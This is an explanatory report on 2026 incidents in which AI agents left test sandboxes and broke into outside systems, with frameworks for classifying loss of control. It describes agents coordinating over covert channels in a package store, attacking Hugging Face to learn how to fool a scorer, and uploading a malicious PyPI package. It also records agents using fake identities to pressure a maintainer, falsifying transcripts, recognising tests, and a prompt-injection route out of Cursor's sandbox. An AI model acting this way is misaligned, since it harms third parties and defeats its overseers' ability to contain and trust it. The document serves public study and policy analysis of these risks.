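# Are AI systems that can break containment a new class of danger?

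## What does it mean to call AI a new kind of danger?

In July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their test environments and got past the security of outside organisations (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Some people concluded that advanced AI is a hazard unlike any earlier technology. Others saw a familiar kind of computer intrusion, made possible by careless testing. They disagree about both what happened and what would make a danger new.

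### Models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so copying the weights amounts to copying the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, where "general-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task. Models stop counting as frontier AI as more capable ones appear, and a model that qualified two years ago no longer does.

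Some developers keep their models' weights on their own machines and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, in about a year people will be able to download models that can do what only a few companies' models can do today, and run them on their own hardware.

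A model on its own only produces outputs, such as text. An AI agent is a model with tools and a task, and it chooses and carries out its own steps. For example, it might run a command, read the result and pick the next command. According to Casper and colleagues, one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents can directly affect the systems they connect to. If a chatbot writes a bad command, a person still has to decide whether to run it, whereas an agent runs the command itself.

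Developers put agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, and restrict which code it can run and whether its actions affect the outside world. Tests of hacking ability depend on sandboxes because testers must give the model computers to break into and keep it from reaching any others.

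Hacking ability is also dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that the capabilities that let language models attack computers also let them analyse threats and build defences. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives a similar example from biology, where a model that helps design drugs might also help make a new pathogen.

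Dual use, though, requires a person to choose the harmful use, and the usual controls, such as export licences and checks on buyers, all depend on there being such a person. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, people at OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

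### Three claims in one phrase

People who call AI a new kind of danger may mean that the harm could be larger than before, that it comes about differently, or that the usual protections no longer work. They can easily treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another.

The most familiar claim is about the size of the danger. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading researchers signed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the statement as a reason to take the warnings seriously, and adds that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) described AI's destructive potential as similar to that of nuclear weapons. These comparisons are alarming, but they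 put AI in an existing class of dangers. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, accepted that AI might become a threat to human existence, but concluded that its risk is essentially like that of any powerful technology and that it would not be the first such threat.

The claim that AI causes harm in a new way is separate from any claim about how much harm it causes. When a bridge collapses, nothing has searched for a way to make it fail. A burglary does involve a search for a way in, but a person has decided to commit it. The agents at OpenAI searched for weak points as a burglar would, though no person had decided on the break-in. People who say that AI harms differently usually mean this combination, which can occur in an event that does very little damage.

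Casper and colleagues supply evidence both for and against the view that the usual protections still work. They judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents but developers lacked the incentive to use them, which amounts to a finding of negligence. But they also report that AI systems now show abilities and behaviour that undermine human control, including the ability to recognise a test, and they call this "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Running the same tests more diligently would not obviously help with that problem.

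All three are claims about what kind of hazard AI is, not how likely it is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. If that finding is right, the risk is lower than many fear, but the finding doesn't settle what kind of hazard a loss of control would be.

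### When more becomes different

Speed alone can sometimes make a danger new, so AI may be a new kind of danger even if, as is often argued, it only does old things faster. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, attributes the novelty of the Hugging Face attack to the speed and autonomy of the operator, "not the moves it makes". The center monitors attacks on the internet, and it is probably right about the moves.

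When a pan of oil catches fire on a stove, covering it with a lid in the first minute will put it out. If nobody covers it, the flames reach the cupboards and hot gas collects under the ceiling. At roughly 600 °C, the gas radiates enough heat to ignite nearly everything in the room at once, which firefighters call flashover. The chemistry is the same as in the first minute, but there is now so much fire that the lid is useless and people should leave instead of fighting it. The difference in degree became a difference in kind when the response that used to work stopped working. That point depends on the response as well as the fire, and a kitchen with sprinklers may never reach it.

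A cyberattack using only familiar steps could be new in the same sense if it moved through them faster than defenders could find and close the gaps. OpenAI nearly conceded this when it called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

### Three tests

Three tests make the phrase "new kind of danger" precise enough to check against evidence. A technology that passes a test counts as new by that test, so a pass is the worrying result.

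Under the mechanism test, a danger is new if it causes harm in a way that no earlier technology did. X-rays met this test in the 1890s because they injured people without heat, impact or poison, and the victims felt nothing at the time. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after years of exposure. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, was far more powerful than gunpowder but did not meet the test, because it also killed people by blast.

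Under the methods test, a danger is new if established safety methods fail in a way that more care would not fix. Software met this test because it defeated the usual protection against broken parts, which was to fit a spare. Two sound parts seldom break at the same moment, but two copies of a program contain the same mistake and can fail on it at the same time. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main guidance unit and its backup ran identical software and shut down on the same error within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket was destroyed less than a minute after liftoff, and a third identical unit would not have saved it. The jet airliner did not meet the test, even though two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air in 1954. The cause was metal fatigue, which railway engineers had studied in the previous century, and the remedy was better design and much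 more thorough testing of a kind engineers already understood.

Under the recovery test, a danger is new if a single failure could be impossible to put right. A failure can be put right, even if people die, when the harm ends and people can repair the damage and learn from it before the next failure. By this test, the steam boiler was not a new danger. When the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, more than a thousand people died, but the harm did not spread beyond the ship. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, did count as a new danger in the 1970s, because an escaped microbe might multiply and be impossible to recapture. Eden recounts that the scientists who met at Asilomar in California called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments and drew up safety guidelines so that research could continue,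 and he judges that these measures worked.

Published weights raise the same difficulty as the microbe, because a company can switch off a model on its own machines but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues describe the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Bengio and colleagues include irreversibility in their definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face attack does not meet that definition, because OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. Even so, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. Booth adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. That is true,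 but even a terrible blackout can end, so the point concerns the size of the harm rather than whether it can be stopped.

A technology can meet one test for being a new kind of danger without meeting the others, and it may later stop meeting that test. X-rays harmed people in a new way, but within a few decades lead screens, distance and dose limits had made them a routine hospital tool.

### What depends on the answer

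If the danger from AI is of an old kind, society can reuse many of its existing safeguards. Engineers know how to put several barriers around a hazard, courts know how to hold a careless operator liable, and regulators know how to license a plant and investigate an accident. People readily compare AI to familiar hazards. According to ABC News, Zahra Timsah, who runs the AI governance company i-GENTIC AI, compared safeguards for AI agents to a car's seat belt, air bags and brakes, which should be in place before anyone drives it.

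The advice is sensible, but car safety testing assumes that a car behaves in a crash test as it would on the road, and the same may not be true of AI. (Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had written software to make them do so.) Casper and colleagues want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may perform below its ability. A regulator who copied the crash test without allowing for this could get reassuring results that show little about how a model behaves in use.

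Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary danger as unprecedented. They may then spend years devising new institutions while neglecting existing precautions. SANS Internet Storm Center drew basic lessons from the July attack, such as isolating systems that run code and monitoring credentials. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, warns that loose phrases such as "rogue AI" could lead people to overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

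Public bodies are already allocating money and staff based on their answers to this question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislators have also had to guess at an answer. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the Hugging Face incident would not have required a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

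### Who takes which side

In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI called it "a new kind of security incident" and said it was unprecedented. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the attack as a warning not to make the models any smarter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, ABC News reported. People who think AI is a new kind of danger often argue that a system pursuing a goal may work around the people trying to stop it.

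Eden and many security practitioners take the opposite view, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that society can absorb as it absorbed earlier ones. In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) blames flawed evaluations for the breakouts and rejects the idea of rogue models. Thickstun adds that OpenAI has a motive to present its models as dangerous, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors take danger as a sign of power. That is a fair reason to discount the company's wording, but not to doubt that the attack happened. Booth notes that Hugging Face had reported it to the police before knowing whose models were responsible.

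Both sides also appeal to history. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) places the fear of AI in a long line of existential fears about new technologies, including the steam engine and nuclear energy. Nuclear energy fits this argument poorly, because nuclear weapons gave people good reason to be afraid. People also feared AI before any machine could justify the fear. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Less than a decade later, Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from seeking their own objectives.

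## What counts as breaking containment?

The first computer scientists to study how to confine a program worried that software might leak its customers' secrets. This was a more ordinary concern than Turing's and Wiener's worries about machines that did not yet exist.

### From leaky software to the boxed AI

In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a company might run its confidential accounts through a program that a stranger had written. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The program has to read the accounts to do its job, but it must not pass them to anyone else, including its author. Even if it can't write files or send messages, it could encode figures in the bill for its services. It could also alternate between working the processor hard and letting it idle, in a pattern that a second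 program on the same machine reads as ones and zeros. Lampson called a route like this a covert channel, because nobody had meant it to carry information.

Complete isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call any other program is rarely useful. Lampson therefore required that any program called by a confined program be either trustworthy or confined as well. Covert channels have since appeared among AI agents. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, reports that OpenAI's agents encoded messages in directory names in an internal store of software packages, creating a message board that nobody had planned.

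Engineers who contain physical hazards know roughly what the barrier has to hold, and the hazard does not search for a way out. In that respect, their task is easier than containing an AI system. A reactor sits inside a steel or concrete shell that can withstand the pressure of an accident. Microbiologists handle the most dangerous germs in rooms where the air pressure is lower than outside, so any leak flows inwards.

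In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tested whether an AI could get out through talk alone. He played the AI over a text link, and volunteers who were sure they would never release an AI played its gatekeeper. The first two let him out. He then played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Five games between people, without published transcripts, are weak evidence about AI, but they illustrate that containment also depends on the people who have the power to release the system.

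The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a 2026 hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the attempt and refused.

People who write about technology policy also use "containment" to mean stopping a technology from spreading, as Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, did in *The Coming Wave* (2023). That is a separate matter from confining an AI system, since a company could keep every one of its agents inside a sandbox while ten rivals built the same model.

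Containment also differs from control. If an agent in a sandbox with no way out ignores an order to stop, its operators have lost control of it, but it is still contained. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see.

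### A ladder of events

Headlines use "escaped" for events that have little in common. One way to sort them is by who could still stop each one.

| Event | Who can still end it |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action inside the boundary | The developer, by deleting the sandbox |
| Breakout | The developer, by stopping the run |
| Break-in to another organisation | The developer, together with the victim |
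| Self-exfiltration | Whoever owns the machine that holds the copy |
| Running on hardware nobody has granted | The hardware's owners, if they find it |
| A state that people cannot reverse | Nobody |

An unauthorised action inside the boundary shows that a system will do things its operators never approved. The messages in the directory names are an example. They harmed nobody outside the boundary, and deleting the sandboxes and the package store would have removed every trace of them.

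A breakout also has effects in the outside world. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, one OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could open a public pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service. The model attacked nobody. OpenAI could have stopped it at any moment because the weights never left the company's machines, but stopping a run doesn't retract what it has already published.

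A break-in also has a victim, who did not consent and may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say publicly that its models were responsible until five days later. Switching off the agent also no longer undoes the harm, because stolen passwords remain exposed and planted code remains in place. During one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Miner recounts that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

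After self-exfiltration, the developer can shut down only one of the copies of the model. But the copying is slow enough to catch. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in a little over two hours, but a developer who capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed would have about nine days to notice. So far, self-exfiltration has happened only in staged tests, in which some models copied files that the testers had presented as the models' weights.

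A copied model does nothing until somebody or something runs it. If a thief runs it, the thief is its operator and the police have someone to look for. A system that kept itself running on hardware nobody had granted it would need to steal time on specialised chips or find the money to rent them. In the PyPI episode, Claude needed a phone number to register an account, and tried and failed to raise the money for one. An agent in that position will struggle to pay for a data centre, though Claude did finish the registration after finding a free email provider.

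The top of the ladder adds permanence, and a society could reach it without any AI escaping. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) repeat Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, where the AI undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control could happen even if every system stayed where its owners put it.

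Events can also skip steps. The UK AI Security Institute had permitted internet access in its tests, so the agent with the fake identities attempted a break-in without breaking out. The steps are not ordered by the amount of damage. An unused copy of a model on a rented server ranks higher than an intrusion that shuts down a hospital, because fewer people are able to stop the copy.

### Three published schemes

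The usual name for the whole subject, "loss of control", doesn't distinguish between these events. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would count an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which includes events at the bottom of the ladder. The definition that Bengio and colleagues use, with no clear path back to control, fits only those at the top. The phrase is also broad in older industries such as nuclear power, where regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl and for the loss of a licensed radioactive source.

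Sourbut avoids the phrase "breaking containment" and sorts events by what the AI system does. His four types are breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. By October 2026, he writes, the first two had already happened and the others remained hypothetical but perhaps close. He begins with breaking in because it is familiar. Human criminals and ordinary malware already cause trillions of dollars of damage a year, which he considers largely manageable because defenders keep finding and repairing flaws. The ladder doesn't account for insider infiltration, because an insider has no barrier to cross. An AI system could use access the organisation has already given it to do great harm without ever breaking containment.

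Stix and colleagues sort by consequences instead. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From these they drew three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for a national-level event.
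- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as the extinction of humanity.

They add that the boundaries are not exact. The last two degrees differ enormously, and most of the disasters people fear from AI would fall within the middle degree.

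The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a scheme of alert levels similar to those used for terrorism. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote it, list seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation, self-preserving behaviour and obtaining access or other resources beyond what the operators allowed. The alert level depends mainly on where these signs appear and how often. At Level 0, nobody has observed any. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, Level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

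In February 2026 the scheme's designers took no position on the current level. By August the Institute for Security and Technology had placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2, for two reasons. The behaviour had moved from test environments into live systems that organisations depend on, so Level 1 no longer fitted, and the separate cases all showed the same warning sign, unauthorised resource acquisition.

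A sceptic could argue for a lower level because every one of these agents was in training or under test at the time, and nobody had assigned them to work on the systems they reached. On that view, the behaviour still came only from evaluations, though hardly controlled ones. The institute has to answer that where the effects occur matters more than where the agent is, which is surely right for the people whose systems ran the malicious package.

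The argument for a higher level is harder to answer. Under the February definitions, two or more warning signs in the same system are a mark of Level 3, and three or more in a single case are a mark of Level 4. The institute found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the British case, which makes three. It could reasonably keep the case out of Level 4, which also mentions widespread incidents and measurable harm, because the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of harm. It is much less clear why the case should stay out of Level 3.

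The attack on Hugging Face shows how differently the schemes can classify the same event. Sourbut uses it as his running example, and it involved both breaking out and breaking in, the two types he says have already happened. Under the think tank's scheme, it is a medium alert. Stix and colleagues wrote their definitions before the attack, but under them it would almost certainly be a Deviation, their mildest degree, because the damage was far below national scale and OpenAI could stop the runs.

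They would differ more sharply on a model that copied its weights to a rented server and then did nothing. The closest of Sourbut's types is "full escape". The think tank could justify Level 3, since the copying would combine self-preserving behaviour with unauthorised resource acquisition. Judged by consequences, however, the event could only be a Deviation because its severity would be negligible, even though a hidden copy is hard to contain. A scheme based on damage cannot identify such an event until the damage starts. That is a serious weakness for the recovery test, because by then it may be too late to correct the failure.

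### Three causes of a breach

In 1968, keepers at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, repeatedly found an orangutan named Fu Manchu outside his enclosure. The head keeper assumed that somebody had left a door unlocked and was ready to fire whoever had done it. Then he caught Fu Manchu slipping the latch with a piece of wire, which the orangutan hid in his mouth between escapes.

All three published schemes would classify the orangutan's escapes the same way whether a keeper had left the door unlocked, the latch had worn out, or the animal had picked it. For deciding whether a danger is new, the cause of the escape matters more than how far he got.

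In several of the 2026 cases, nobody had closed the barrier. Anthropic told Claude in its test prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that ran the tests, gave it access. Miner, who writes for people who run school computer systems, compares this to a vendor's promise that a product does not keep student data. The promise is only a description, and what counts is how somebody has set up the network. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI agents that got into Australian and American government databases after failing at their assigned tasks. He argues that OpenAI had not expected what the agents did but had not restricted it either. If he is right, there was no barrier to break, but his evidence is thin, since he infers the lack of limits largely from the wording of a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's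 chief executive.

A barrier that is in place can also fail without the contained system looking for a weakness. In July 2026 the company Pillar Security reported a series of flaws in coding assistants, including Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent worked in a sandbox and was allowed to write files there. One of those files held settings for the editor, which ran outside the sandbox and carried out any command it found in them. An attacker only had to plant an instruction in a document that the agent would read. The agent would copy the command into the settings file, and the editor would run it outside the sandbox. Lampson's rule covers this case, because the editor acted on a confined program's output but was neither confined itself nor safe to trust with that output. Cursor's makers have since fixed the flaw.

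OpenAI's sandbox failed for a different reason. Its only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages, and the models found and exploited a vulnerability in that service. Nobody had left the route open for them, and no outsider had planted instructions.

Only a breach of this last kind bears directly on the mechanism test. A misconfigured network will let out any program that tries to connect, and an editor that runs whatever commands it finds in a file will run one typed by a person. A less capable program could get out in the same way, so these breaches are not evidence that AI is a new sort of hazard. In the OpenAI breach, the models' capability did make the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the flaw was not new and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and stopped. Unlike the steam in a nuclear plant, the models had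 become better at getting through the same barrier.

Finding a way through a barrier is not enough to make AI systems a new class of danger, since burglars and at least one orangutan have done it too. Whether any earlier technology searched for a way through like this is an open question. The breach also depended on a flaw that people could have found and fixed first, so carelessness and a capable agent can both cause the same breach.

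The cause can differ at each barrier. In Anthropic's tests, the sandbox was open because it was misconfigured. But the three organisations outside it had their own defences, which nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had switched off, and Claude still gained access to their production systems. In the PyPI case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged and uploaded the package.

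## What have AI systems done outside their limits?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented of the year's incidents, because OpenAI published a long technical account and outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning. It is also the largest; most other known cases involved a single agent.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI recounts that on 8 May, during training, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way out through the internal package store, one of the few tools it had, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write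 their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI saw the notes and some of the forbidden access.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity became so heavy that the store stopped working. OpenAI's staff investigated the next day, found signs of the takeover and took the store offline. They blocked the known vulnerable paths, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

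### The attack

The July evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

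ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. This was a defect in the exercises, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible targets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. It is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible target posted a request for help in the package store, which became a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

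The agents soon divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the rest. The agents also had conflicts and duplicated a good deal of work. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, however long it ran.

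On 10 July an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The next day, agents found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of the company's machines. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also obtained some internal data, four private code repositories, and passwords and keys for Hugging Face's live systems. They proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never reached the product.

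OpenAI and the investigators describe the agents' motive a little differently. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of the first message, the agents on the board could produce the secret string for any exercise. They held back because they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face to look for other test runs that might show them how to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built the check they expected.

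In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither describes any wish to damage Hugging Face. But agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and they still joined because it would help the group. Their training in collaboration may explain this, though the investigators did not have the chance to find out.

### Discovery and shutdown

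Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face described tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. When it published its findings on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe.

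An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July concerned a separate incident, in which agents in later runs had left their sandbox and taken administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own research network. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack, and OpenAI told the public the following day. Its statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alarm, but by then the attack had been over for six days and Hugging Face had been discussing it in public for three.

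The models did not copy themselves anywhere. The agents sent commands to other people's computers, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, which OpenAI could have switched off at any point. Early on 12 July, many runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine, including all the central coordinators of the attack they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which gives some idea of what a shutdown would have done, although the drop was partly because the agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer.

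OpenAI needed more than one attempt to shut everything down. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version that it had missed.

### How good is the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, though they say every important removal was marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's model. They acknowledge that some drafting decisions were influenced by a worry that publishing an inquiry might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

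Their figures for the number of agents and messages are probably close to correct. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. The results suggested that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

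The account of the agents' motives is less certain. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to have AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but subtler falsifications would be harder to find.

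The inquiry did not examine some important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, how much damage Hugging Face suffered, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The fact that 700 agents took part in the attack shows how readily they joined this project, but not how far they would have gone.

### One faulty test, several companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, affecting three organisations. All six runs took place in Irregular's misconfigured test environments, where Claude was looking for hidden data inside a fictional company.

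In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the fictional company's name. Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude put the malicious package on PyPI. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

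The two victims that Anthropic reached before publishing had noticed nothing, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed those incidents. Anthropic's own count was also too low because its search had overlooked a batch of transcripts. In August, the company came across them and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else of similar severity.

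Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It reasoned this way because Claude kept writing that everything it encountered was simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the model's statements about its own beliefs. Researchers restarted the PyPI run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

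The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no self-exfiltration. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but this assessment is more critical than the first, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

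Meta's case also came from Irregular's tests. Meta said in a statement that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta did not name the victim. Two days after the 5 August disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question the company's sandboxing and its ability to detect such behaviour.

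OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case of its own on 4 August, separate from the one involving Hugging Face. In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a real website that it wrongly treated as part of the simulation, and found and used credentials to operate the site.

These cases overlap more than the headlines suggested. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the later disclosures to the problem that Anthropic had reported. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name for one scenario without realising that it matched a little-known web domain, and models from several developers then attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says the site lacked common protections, so breaking in is weak evidence of any model's abilities.

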